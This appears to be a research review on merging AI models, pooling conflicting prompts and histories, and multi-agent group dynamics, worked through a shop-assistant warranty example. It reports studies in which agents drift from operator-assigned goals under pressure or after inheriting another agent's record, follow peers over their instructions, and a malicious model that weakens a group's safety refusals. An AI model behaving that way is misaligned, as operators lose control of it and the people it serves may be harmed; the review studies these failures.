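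The numbers *p* and *q* set how much the two safety penalties count. The distance accounts for how strongly each direction in the weights affects the model's predictions. The paper's derivation shows that the first penalty, used alone, produces an ordinary weighted average of the parents' changes. The method gives larger weights to the parents with better alignment scores.

The second penalty requires a set of safety prompts. The method finds the directions in the weights that most affect the starting model's responses to these prompts, and penalises movement in those directions. Suppose a model has two weights, only the first affects safety, and the parents' average would raise both by 2. If the method uses squared distance and the safety penalty on a change *x* to the first weight is 4*x*², it minimises (*x* − 2)² + 4*x*². The minimum is at *x* = 0.4, so the merge keeps a fifth of the change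 to the first weight and all of the change to the second.

The third penalty applies when the merged model's alignment score falls below a floor, set as a fraction of the starting model's score. The score is the Alignment Quality Index, which measures how clearly the network's internal activity separates safe from unsafe behaviour. If the starting model scores 0.90 and the fraction is 0.95, the floor is 0.855. A merge that scores 0.87 avoids this penalty, while one that scores 0.84 incurs one proportional to the square of its 0.015 shortfall.

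Roy and colleagues tested AlignMerge on five families of models by merging instruction-tuned and safety-trained models with specialists. On Llama 3 8B, the two specialists produced toxic output about 25% of the time and the safety-trained model did so 6.1% of the time. The rate was 22.7% after merging by plain averaging and 8.3% after merging with AlignMerge. The AlignMerge model scored below the better specialist on instruction following, reasoning and helpfulness, by at most 1.1 points, although Roy and colleagues write in the abstract that it matches or exceeds the best one.

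Several of the paper's measures favour AlignMerge by design. The method optimises the alignment index directly, so its high score of 0.77 on that index is weak evidence of safety. The paper's figures on movement in safety-sensitive directions and on breaches of the floor are weak evidence for the same reason. Roy and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on the index and point to the toxicity results and to ratings from a language model acting as judge, which are more persuasive because the method doesn't optimise them. The judge rated AlignMerge 8.4, the safety-trained model 8.3 and the plain average 7.0.

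One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the formula. Without the third penalty, the merge scored 0.71 on the index. The starting model scored 0.62, and by the paper's definition the floor could be no higher than that, so the penalty for a merge at 0.71 would already be zero. Restoring the penalty should then have changed little, yet the full method scored 0.77. Perhaps they set a higher floor in practice, or the optimisation reached a different solution for some other reason.

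The comparison with SafeMERGE, which produced toxic output 11.8% of the time in these tests, also needs caution. Roy and colleagues describe a version that compares each layer with the safety-trained model and replaces it completely if the two disagree. The original, by Djuhera and colleagues, compares each layer with the direction of alignment training and blends the two models' changes. If the tests used the version Roy and colleagues describe, they don't show how the original would have performed.

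Ma and colleagues proposed another repair, LED-Merging, in 2025. According to Choudhary and colleagues, it uses gradients to estimate which neurons each parent model relies on and isolates the updates that conflict. They suggest trying it on their grading and refusing models, which would be a harder test than most of these repairs have faced. A model can achieve low toxicity and give few harmful answers by refusing more, but to keep the grades, the merged model would have to preserve a judgement that refusal tends to replace.

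## Experiments with clashing instructions in one model

Instances of the same model can be merged by pooling their system prompts, saved notes or past conversations in one context. This is easier to study in controlled experiments than weight merging, because researchers can swap the order of two sentences and hold everything else fixed.

### Two prompts that conflict on one request

Suppose the shop's two assistants run on the same weights and their system prompts agree on nearly everything. Both prompts tell the assistant to quote current prices, give realistic delivery dates and reply in the customer's language. Under the sales prompt, the assistant must also recommend the extended warranty with every appliance. Under the protective prompt, it must never recommend a warranty that costs more than half the price of the item. Recommending a £30 warranty on a £400 fridge satisfies both prompts,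 but no answer can satisfy both for the £20 kettle, because its £15 warranty costs more than half the kettle's price.

The table shows what the merged assistant would do about the kettle under five possible rules and two ways of pooling the prompts.

| Rule | Both prompts in the system message, sales prompt first | Sales prompt in the system message, protective prompt in a later saved note |
|---|---|---|
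| Higher-ranked source wins | Undecided, because the ranks are equal | Recommends the warranty |
| First instruction wins | Recommends it | Recommends it |
| Latest instruction wins | Doesn't recommend it | Doesn't recommend it |
| More specific instruction wins | Doesn't recommend it | Doesn't recommend it |
| Trained persona decides | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

A person given both prompts would probably treat the rule about expensive warranties as an exception to the general rule. A model might instead follow whichever prompt the engineer pasted first.

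The conflict is also easy to miss. If 2 in 100 conversations involve an item like the kettle, a random sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of containing none. In such a sample, the merged assistant would look identical to both of its components.

### Ranking instructions by source

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy that ranks the system message above the user's messages, and the user's messages above text returned by a tool, such as a web page. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, a 2026 paper, describes the early training method, in which developers show the model artificial conflicts and teach it to follow the higher-ranked instruction. The hierarchy helps an operator keep control of a chatbot, but it does not cover conflicts between two prompts of equal rank.

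Early tests found that models often ignored the ranking. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined each of 100 writing tasks with each of six pairs of contradictory requirements, such as at least 10 sentences and fewer than 5. They put one requirement in the system message and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, for a total of 1,200 conflicts. Six models from 2024 followed a requirement 75% to 91% of the time when it was the only one given. When two requirements conflicted, the models obeyed the system message less often, with averages ranging from 9.6% for a small Qwen model to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini.

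The models also had preferences unrelated to the instructions' rank. When both conflicting requirements were in the user's message, all six models tended to choose lowercase over capitals and more sentences over fewer. In a merge, such a preference could decide a conflict that the engineer thought they had settled in the prompt.

More recent models do better on a different test. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time and the user's request over a tool's output 69.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% and 97.2%, while a large Qwen 3 model scored 60.4% and 5.4%. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security company.

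The rise in scores since *Control Illusion* probably reflects real progress, but the scores aren't directly comparable. Geng and colleagues gave no credit to an answer that met neither requirement, whereas many of the newer conflicts involve prohibitions, which a model can satisfy by refusing the request. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also found that, of eight models, some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others the channel made no difference.

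### Order and message boundaries

A system message comes first, is sent through a special channel and often carries a label identifying it as policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these features. They had Claude Opus 5 agents write 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five incompatible instructions, such as five ways of capitalising a field name. They reviewed the scenarios, then moved the same text between the system message, user messages, tool results and saved memory notes. They tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, most of them with step-by-step reasoning both on and off.

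One of their comparisons closely resembles pasting two prompts together. When an operator's policy and a configuration file shared the system message, replies followed the second instruction only 11% to 36% of the time. These figures, like the others below unless noted, exclude replies that followed neither instruction. The result suggests that pasting the sales prompt first would usually lead to a warranty recommendation.

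When a user's instruction and a memory note shared one message, whichever came first won 72% to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, the first one won only 23% to 63% of the time. For most of the Qwen 3 models, splitting the pooled text into two messages, with the wording unchanged, would therefore change which instruction was likely to win.

The model families also differed in how often they followed an instruction in the system message over a later, conflicting one. Qwen 3 models did so in 6% to 17% of conflicts, Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow an instruction hierarchy, in 63% and 76%. The same pooled context could therefore make one model act as a sales-minded assistant and another as a protective one.

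Laddha and colleagues didn't test whether a more specific instruction beats a general one. Their instructions were also mostly single lines about harmless software tasks, so a conflict over how to treat customers might turn out differently. But their results are a reason not to predict the outcome of a large merge from small ones, because two models that follow the same instruction in every two-way conflict can still follow different ones when three instructions clash.

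An engineer can reduce the uncertainty by stating which instruction takes precedence. Geng and colleagues labelled the requirements and said which to prefer, which raised how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed the higher-priority one from 20% to 77%. Laddha and colleagues found that reasoning helped most Qwen models follow numbered priorities. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B followed them in 98.5% of replies that chose an option, but only 87% when replies that chose neither counted as failures.

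The merged assistant is unlikely to alert anyone to the conflict. Laddha and colleagues used keyword searches to look for a warning or hedge about it, and found one in at most 2.9% of the replies they checked for any model.

### Contradictions within one set of principles

Even when one prompt clearly takes precedence over another, each can still contain conflicts. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts in the documents that developers use to guide training. They drew pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values, most of them desirable, and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in each pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The model has to choose between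 doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). In a set of 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of them.

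To see whether the written principles were at fault, Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. All five answers broke the rules on 9.7% of requests in the group with the highest disagreement, compared with 0.7% in the group with the lowest. When they read the cases more closely, they found direct contradictions between principles.

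The counts depend on three language model judges, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. Answers that the judges considered ambiguous also counted as failures. Some of the five-way failures could come from hard requests that every model handled badly.

When the written principles left the choice open, models from the same developer often showed similar preferences. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favour efficiency. This is some evidence for the last rule in the kettle table. If two pooled prompts are equally authoritative, the model's trained persona may determine which one it follows, and the choice would then reflect the base model more than either prompt.

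Pooling also creates conflicts that nobody intended. A set of ten principles contains 45 pairs that could clash, and its author can check them. Combining two such sets gives 190 pairs, 100 of which join principles from different authors who may never have seen each other's work.

### Losing a persona during a conversation

A system prompt's influence can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. In an early experiment in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different system prompts and let them talk for eight rounds. For example, one copy might be told to reply in French and the other to be full of joy. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score whether the answer still followed the system prompt.

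On average across 200 pairs of personas, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's, although it had seen only the partner's messages and never the prompt itself. Pooling two instances' histories could therefore transfer one instance's manner even if the engineer left out that instance's instructions.

Li and colleagues suggested that the model attends less to the system prompt as other text accumulates. In one part of a smaller LLaMA model, the share of attention on the prompt fell sharply from one turn to the next. Their evidence showed that attention to the prompt and persona stability declined together, but not that one caused the other, though a method that increased attention to the prompt did make the persona more stable.

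These models are old, and drift doesn't necessarily continue until the original prompt has no influence. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses experiments with rewriting tasks and simulated users to argue that drift can settle at a stable level, and that reminders and similar interventions can change that level.

### Agents under pressure to change goals

Speaking French is easy to score but is a weak example of a goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested more substantial goals by having models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, news stories and emails from stakeholders pushed it towards the other goal without directly ordering it to switch.

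The goal drift score was the fall in the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks matching its goal, compared with a run without pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. With an ordinary prompt, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a firm reminder that the assigned goal was the only one reduced drift significantly in every case. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens, the pieces of words that models process.

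Arike and colleagues also found signs that agents increasingly copied patterns from their own earlier actions as the context grew longer. If so, a new agent might copy another agent's actions just as readily.

### Taking over another agent's history

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this by making a model continue from a record that another model had produced. Of the experiments with instructions and histories, this comes closest to an instance taking over another's past. They used the same investment simulation and measured drift at each step as

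drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

A score of 0 means that all the money fits the goal, and 1 means that none does.

On their own, the seven newer configurations tested held to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift, despite the pressure, but GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then placed the whole record of one of its drifting runs in the context of each newer model and let that model manage the fund for 10 more steps. The system prompt still contained the instruction to maximise profit.

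Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, continued GPT-4o mini's drift and generally made it worse. In one transcript, the Qwen model praised a renewable energy holding for "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability". Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on usually recognised the profit goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

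In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to reduce emissions first and switch to profit once the fund reached a target. GPT-4o mini ran the first phase and ten steps of the next, and then a newer model took over. When the first phase lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift. When it lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did, so drift seems to be harder to correct after a longer inherited history.

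Part of this drift came from the portfolio, though. The new model inherited GPT-4o mini's low-emission stocks as well as its messages, and several models invested new money for profit but never sold the old holdings. An agent that inherits $90 million in the wrong stocks and puts a new $10 million into the right ones would have a drift score of 0.9, even though everything it bought fitted its goal. Menon and colleagues count the failure to sell as drift because the prompt told the agent to use the entire budget, including earlier investments. Without that instruction, GPT-5 mini also had trouble returning fully to the profit goal. Giving a model the old portfolio without the messages, or the messages without the portfolio, would show how much each contributed.

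The inherited record also came from a single run by a single model. The ten random seeds in the main experiment varied only what happened after the takeover, so the results provide little evidence about how much drift a different history would cause.

### Trained preferences and the inherited record

In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. Menon and colleagues then rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions, without announcing the change, and the model continued from its own history. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. With reasoning on, Claude usually noticed the new instruction. In one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate", blaming itself for actions that had correctly followed the old prompt.

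The models almost always pursued one goal or the other and extremely rarely mixed the two. This is dominance, in the terms used for the shop. A small change in the prompt or the history could change which goal dominated.

A trained preference for environmental goals could also contribute to three of Gemini 2.5 Flash's results. The model drifted towards low emissions after taking over from GPT-4o mini, moved to low emissions at once when prompted to, and chose the emissions goal when the system prompt set a profit goal and the next user message set an emissions goal. Menon and colleagues raise the possibility that existing preferences shape how a model interprets its goal. Repeating the takeover with the two goals exchanged would help to test this.

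A second simulation gives some evidence against that explanation. The prompt told agents to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room queue, while they were pressured to put the sickest first. Most newer models stuck to the insurance rule, and only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. If trained preferences easily overrode prompts, agents should have put the sickest first more often. The task was also simpler, since an agent could repair an inherited queue by sorting it again. Drift here would have meant treating the sickest patients first, so a low drift score isn't necessarily desirable.

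Obeying the instruction hierarchy didn't protect models from inherited drift. When the system prompt and a user message directly conflicted, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B came next. Yet Qwen was among the models most easily swayed by another agent's history. The standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user in this test, although McCauley and colleagues found that it upheld system messages 91% of the time. Claude may have read the user's message as an update instead of a violation, since it wrote in one transcript that its goal had been changed. Someone pooling two histories therefore can't assume that a model will recognize when they contradict each other.

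Other experiments on handing work between models measure performance instead of goals. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found that the effect of switching models depends on which model goes first and almost disappears between versions of GPT-5. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) also gives the new model the full visible conversation without telling it that another model wrote the earlier replies. Telling the new model this might discourage it from treating the earlier decisions as its own.

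Another option is to pass on less of the history. In *AgentBaton* (2026), a stronger model that took over from a cheaper one generally did at least as well with a log file as with the full context. A log might also carry over less of the previous agent's drift, but that experiment measured only accuracy and cost.

### What remains after the text is gone

The tests of clashing prompts and inherited histories described here all measured which text controlled a model's behaviour at the time. None showed a lasting change in the model, because the weights stayed the same. Qwen3-235B reliably pursued profit when it started with a clean context, and deleting GPT-4o mini's record would give that model a clean context again.

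The effects can still last outside the weights. The fund keeps its low-emission stocks after the conversation ends. A merged shop assistant that follows the sales prompt might save a note that customers expect to hear about the warranty. If the engineer later deletes the sales prompt, the note will still load into the next conversation, and on many of the Qwen models it could outweigh the new system prompt. If a developer then trained the next model on those conversations, the habit could end up in its weights.

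## Experiments with groups of models that must give one answer

A group of models that discuss a question and then give a single answer is also a merged system, because it produces one position from several sets of values. Such groups are easier to study than models merged by averaging their weights, because researchers can record each member's position before the discussion, see when it changes, and question the member again afterwards.

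The comparison between groups and merged systems is limited because group members stay separate and influence each other through text. A group can go wrong through persuasion or copying, which weight merging doesn't involve. Each member also returns to its earlier behaviour once the discussion is out of its context. Groups are therefore better evidence about pooled instructions and histories, which also act through text, than about merged weights. In some experiments, all the members were copies of one model, so the group didn't combine different values.

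### Three models assign blame

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, studied groups made up of different models. They collected 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers judge who was at fault, choosing the posts that had divided readers most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then picked one of five verdicts: the writer was at fault, the other party was, both were, neither was, or more information was needed.

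In the first format, two models answered at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. Their instructions were to prioritize the correct verdict and not to change their minds merely to reach agreement. The table gives percentages of all 1,000 dilemmas.

| Pair | Disagreed at first | Changed verdict | Changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
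| Claude and GPT | 33.9% | Claude, 28.2% | GPT, 3.1% |
| Gemini and GPT | 46.4% | Gemini, 41.2% | GPT, 0.6% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47.0% | Claude, 34.1% | Gemini, 33.3% |

The models could change their verdicts only when they initially disagreed, because the discussion ended as soon as they agreed. Claude therefore changed its verdict in about 83% of its disagreements with GPT, while GPT changed in about 9%. Claude and GPT resolved a disagreement in 24.5% of all dilemmas, and at least 87% of those resolutions must have adopted GPT's original verdict. GPT dominated Gemini too, as at least 98% of their resolutions must have adopted GPT's original verdict.

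However, Gemini didn't always adopt GPT's verdict. It changed its verdict in 41.2% of dilemmas, but the pair settled a disagreement in only 29.0%. Since GPT hardly ever changed its own verdict, Gemini must have tried one that neither model had started with in more than a tenth of all dilemmas. Discussion can evidently move a model to a new position without producing agreement.

### Speaking order

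In the second format, the models answered in turn, and GPT no longer resisted agreement. When it went second, it agreed with Claude straight away in nearly 90% of dilemmas, while Claude, going second, agreed with GPT straight away in only about 40%. The two had agreed in 66% of dilemmas when neither could see the other's answer, so reading GPT's verdict seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree. When Gemini went second, it agreed with either partner about 90% of the time.

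Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the discussions to separate each model's tendency to repeat its own earlier verdict from its tendency to copy a verdict that another model had just given. Each model that had already given a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds of choosing that verdict by 8.68 for GPT, 5.21 for Gemini and 1.05 for Claude. If each model would otherwise choose a certain verdict 20% of the time, then after one other model had chosen it, GPT would choose it 68% of the time, Gemini 57% and Claude 21%.

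GPT was also the most likely of the three to repeat its own earlier verdict, with a multiplier of 8.27. GPT may have favoured whichever verdict appeared first in its context, which would reconcile the two results. The first verdict was its own when both models answered at once, and its partner's when GPT went second. With pooled prompts, many models similarly followed the first of two clashing instructions in a message.

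The same three models could also reach different verdicts depending on the order in which they responded. These groups agreed on almost every dilemma. When GPT responded first and Claude last, the group blamed only the other party in more than 70% of its verdicts, but moving Claude to second place removed this effect.

The models' reasons changed along with their verdicts. Another model labelled the values in each explanation, using a list of 48. GPT appealed more often to personal autonomy and honest communication, and Claude more often to constructive dialogue and resolving conflict. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT's values when they changed their verdicts. When two models started out disagreeing and ended up agreeing, the overlap between their values rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when they never agreed. This doesn't show that the shared values caused the change, because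 a model that switches verdicts for any reason needs an argument for the new one and may reuse the one its partner just gave.

A small change to the prompt also made GPT less dominant. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked the models to balance agreement against correctness, GPT changed its verdict five times as often as before with Claude and eighteen times as often with Gemini, though still less often than its partners. They ran each experiment only once, and newer models have replaced all three, so the exact rates may not hold, but the effects of order are too large to be noise in a sample of 1,000.

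### How conformity traps a group

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, define conformity as the tendency to align with group opinions under social pressure. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, worked out when conformity outweighs a model's own preference. They gave each of 50 copies of a model one of two opposing opinions. At every step, they picked one copy at random, showed it a list of the other 49 copies' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The copies had no memory and didn't see their own previous opinion.

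For almost every model and topic, one formula described the choices. If *m* is the number of copies supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the total, the probability that the next copy chooses A is

*P* = ½ × [1 + tanh(*c* × (*m* + *b*))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, *c* is the strength of conformity, and *b* is the model's bias towards A.

Suppose the shop runs 50 copies of one assistant, which decide together whether to sell the kettle warranty or warn customers against it. Let *c* be 2 and *b* be 0.1 in favour of warning. The model then leans slightly towards warning, so if the group is evenly split, the next copy has a 60% chance of choosing to warn.

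| Copies now in favour of warning | Chance that the next copy chooses to warn |
|---|---|
| 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 77% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 10% | 6% |

When more than about 40% of the copies favour warning, the next copy's chance of choosing it is higher than the current share, so the share tends to grow until nearly every copy favours it. Below 40%, the chance is lower than the current share, so support shrinks until only 3% or 4% of the copies favour it. If 35 of the 50 copies initially favour selling, the group will probably settle on selling, even though every copy leans towards warning.

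A strong enough preference removes the trap. At the same level of conformity, a model that chose to warn more than about 74% of the time when the group was evenly split would bring the group back from any starting point. The trap also disappears if *c* is 1 or less, however weak the preference.

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. One pair set gender self-identification against classification by biological sex. Groups of Gemma 3 27B always settled on self-identification when they started evenly split. When only 30% of the copies supported it at the start, some runs settled on self-identification and others on biological sex. At 10%, nearly all settled on biological sex. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model always settled on renewable energy, whatever the starting split. Llama 3.1 8B, tested on the gender pair,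 also settled on its preferred side from every starting split.

By this formula, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap Gemma, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. In a check on 20 random pairs per model, the formula correctly separated the groups that stayed trapped from those that recovered. A group can also stay trapped after the temporary members who pushed it there have left.

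"Misalignment" in this paper means that a group settles on the opinion it would have rejected if it had started evenly split, which could be the better opinion by human standards. The set-up also encourages copying, because the agents had no facts, no instructions about the topic and no opinion of their own to remember, and could reply only with the opinion they supported. An assistant whose system prompt told it to protect customers would have a stronger reason to resist. But *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents that shared resources, handed work to each other or made group decisions conformed and deferred to authority without being told to.

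### Group size can reverse a preference

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents play a naming game. Two agents drawn at random each chose one of two words, scoring 100 points if they matched or losing 50 if they didn't. Unlike De Marzo's agents, which saw the whole group, each agent remembered its last five encounters and learned nothing about the rest of the group. The researchers used eleven pairs of words and four models, and every group consisted of copies of one model. To simulate thousands of agents, they measured each model's probability of choosing each word after every possible history, then drew choices from those probabilities.

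Groups of 24 agents departed from their members' initial preferences in three ways:

- They amplified a preference, so that a word the members slightly favoured won much more often than its rival.
- They created a preference where members had started out neutral.
- They reversed a preference and settled on the word that members had initially disfavoured.

Amplification is expected, because even a simple majority vote produces it. If each voter independently picks a word 60% of the time, a group of 25 will choose that word about 85% of the time, and a group of 101 about 98% of the time. But voting can't explain how a group creates a preference, because neutral voters would stay at 50% in a group of any size. Given a choice between the words "White" and "African", GPT-4o started out neutral, yet groups of 3, 10, 100 and 1,000 settled on "African" in 59.9%, 72.0%, 98.1% and essentially 100%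 of runs.

The cause must lie in how models respond to past choices. A model might pick the first word 60% of the time when its memory is empty, but the second word 60% of the time after a mixed history. A test of one fresh copy would show a preference for the first word. In a small group, a lucky run of early matches can lead to agreement before the response to mixed histories has much effect. In a large group, luck averages out, so that response determines which word the group adopts. Something like this may explain why Llama 3.1 favoured "straight" over "gay" on its own but reversed its preference in groups of six or more.

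The members' opening preferences did not predict which word a group would settle on. Each of the four models was about equally likely to start with "her" or "his", but groups of the Qwen and Phi models settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the word pair. Large groups of Llama agents never agreed on two of the word pairs.

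Choosing a matching word is very different from choosing a goal, and Flint and colleagues say that what they call collective misalignment isn't misalignment with human values. They found that larger groups still created and strengthened preferences when agents could also give short reasons, but they haven't established whether reversal still occurs under that condition. The result still raises a problem for anyone who tests components separately, because a test with an empty context measures a component's opening preference, while the combined system's behaviour may depend on how components react to each other's choices.

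### How a changed value spreads

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured that reaction directly in *ValueFlow*. They took 56 values, including social power, honesty and national security, from the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard psychological questionnaire. For each value they wrote ten yes-or-no questions, some worded so that agreement counts against the value. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10, and the agent's score for a value was the average over its ten questions.

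Their first measure, β-susceptibility, describes a single agent. The agent reads answers from five others, and prompts push some of those five towards one extreme. The researchers vary the push and fit a straight line:

agent's score = β × average score of the answers it read + constant

If β is 0.6 and the average of the answers falls from 8 to 3, the agent's own score falls by 3 points. An agent with a β of 0 ignores the others, and one with a β of 1 moves as far as their average does.

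The second measure, system susceptibility, describes a whole network. It is the average change in the scores of the agents that produce the final output, divided by the size of the change the researchers introduced. If they shift one agent by 5 points and the two output agents move by 1 and 2 points, the system susceptibility is 1.5 / 5, or 0.3.

Across the 56 values, the average β ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, with GPT-4o at 0.41. β varied more between values than between models. Qwen3-8B, the model used for most of the tests, shifted little on social power, true friendship and self-discipline, but shifted easily on detachment and preserving its public image. A combined system could therefore keep one component's position on friendship but lose its position on detachment, even with the same agents in the same arrangement.

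Five varied answers also influenced Qwen more than five near-identical ones with roughly the same average score. If one component contributes several copies to a group, copies with different contexts would therefore probably have more influence than copies that repeat each other.

To test how far a change travels, Liu and colleagues built a network of eight rounds with five agents each, in which every agent read all the answers from the previous round. They pushed all five agents in the first round only. The push on detachment (β = 0.98) was still visible many rounds later, while the push on social power (β = 0.28) disappeared almost immediately. Simple multiplication gives the same pattern. If each round passes on a share β of the change, then after seven more rounds 87% of the change in detachment would remain, about 2% of the change in being successful (β = 0.59), and almost none of the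 change in social power.

The effect of a push also depended on the shape of the network. Liu and colleagues pushed one agent at a time in chains, trees, stars, meshes and layered networks. A push changed the output more if it started at a central agent or one whose answers could reach more of the output agents. It changed the output less if the pushed agent also read many unaffected answers. An agent with a β of 0.56, Qwen's average, should move by 5.6 points if it reads a single answer that has shifted by 10 points. If it reads five answers and only one has shifted by 10 points, their average moves by 2 points and the agent should move by about 1.1.

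A system in which the protective assistant sits at the end of a chain and reads only the sales assistant's draft is therefore different from one in which it also reads four other drafts. The experiments measured only the agents' answers to questions, and the prompts used to push the agents demanded extreme positions. The experiments also left out lasting memory and loops in which an agent could influence itself through others.

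### Disagreeable members

A change in how members talk doesn't always change what the group produces. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, made agents disagreeable by telling them they were very unkind, uncooperative, selfish and so on. They then had teams write software, develop research ideas, and bargain over the price of a product. For the software and research work, a language model counted how many milestones each team reached.

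In the software task, disagreement rose from almost nothing to about half of all classified contributions for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Grok-3, but only Grok-3 reached significantly fewer milestones. Keluskar and colleagues suggest this is because code has to meet formal requirements even when the team discusses it rudely. In the research task, which has no such requirements, GPT-4o teams fell from 10.5 milestones to 3.5, while Claude teams didn't get worse.

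Bargaining came closest to a conflict of goals, because each dollar that one side gained cost the other a dollar. Pairs of GPT-4o agents reached a deal in 37% of negotiations normally, 71% when prompted to be agreeable and 1% when prompted to be disagreeable. The disagreeable pairs still revised their opening offers in 90% of runs, but they almost never accepted one. When the researchers replaced the prompt's hostile adjectives with words such as "direct" and "skeptical of consensus", the deal rate for GPT-4o pairs rose to 16%, so the hostile wording caused much of the drop.

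Within each of these teams, all the agents had the same personality. A smaller pilot put one disagreeable agent in first, second or third position in an otherwise ordinary team, so it is the better test of mixing. The table shows the milestones reached.

| Model and task | Ordinary team | One, first place | One, second place | One, third place | All disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, software | 11.05 | 10.90 | 10.70 | 9.30 | 9.50 |
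| GPT-4o, research | 10.47 | 9.70 | 4.20 | 7.60 | 3.53 |
| Grok-3, software | 14.15 | 12.30 | 7.10 | 7.60 | 10.90 |
| Grok-3, research | 17.00 | 13.60 | 12.90 | 13.10 | 11.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, software | 12.06 | 9.20 | 5.33 | 10.10 | 8.80 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, research | 9.75 | 6.10 | 7.67 | 4.00 | 5.82 |

Five of the 18 mixed teams scored below both uniform teams, whereas a compromise would have put every mixed team between the two. Keluskar and colleagues recommend putting a disagreeable critic in first place and say that this can match or slightly exceed the ordinary team's results, but in their table it never does. This was only a pilot, so some of the lower scores could be due to chance.

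### One malicious member

In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added a malicious model to a group of five specialist versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made the sixth model malicious by prompting it, altering its internal activity, fine-tuning it on bad answers or rewarding it for bad answers. They combined the models in eight ways and tested each combination on ten datasets. On average, the malicious model lowered scores by 7.12% on reasoning and 7.94% on safety.

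The study is especially useful here because it combined the same models through text, next-word scores and weights. The table shows scores on CocoNot, a test of whether a system declines requests it should decline, when the malicious model trained on reversed rewards was included. Higher scores are better.

| Way of combining | Five specialists | With the malicious model |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.298 | 0.242 |
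| Giving each other feedback | 0.296 | 0.254 |
| Averaging next-word scores | 0.499 | 0.454 |
| Merging weights, DARE with TIES | 0.549 | 0.529 |
| Merging weights, greedy soup | 0.444 | 0.430 |

In these rows, the choice of method changed the score more than the malicious model did. Five well-behaved specialists scored 0.298 when they debated and 0.549 when DARE with TIES merged their weights.

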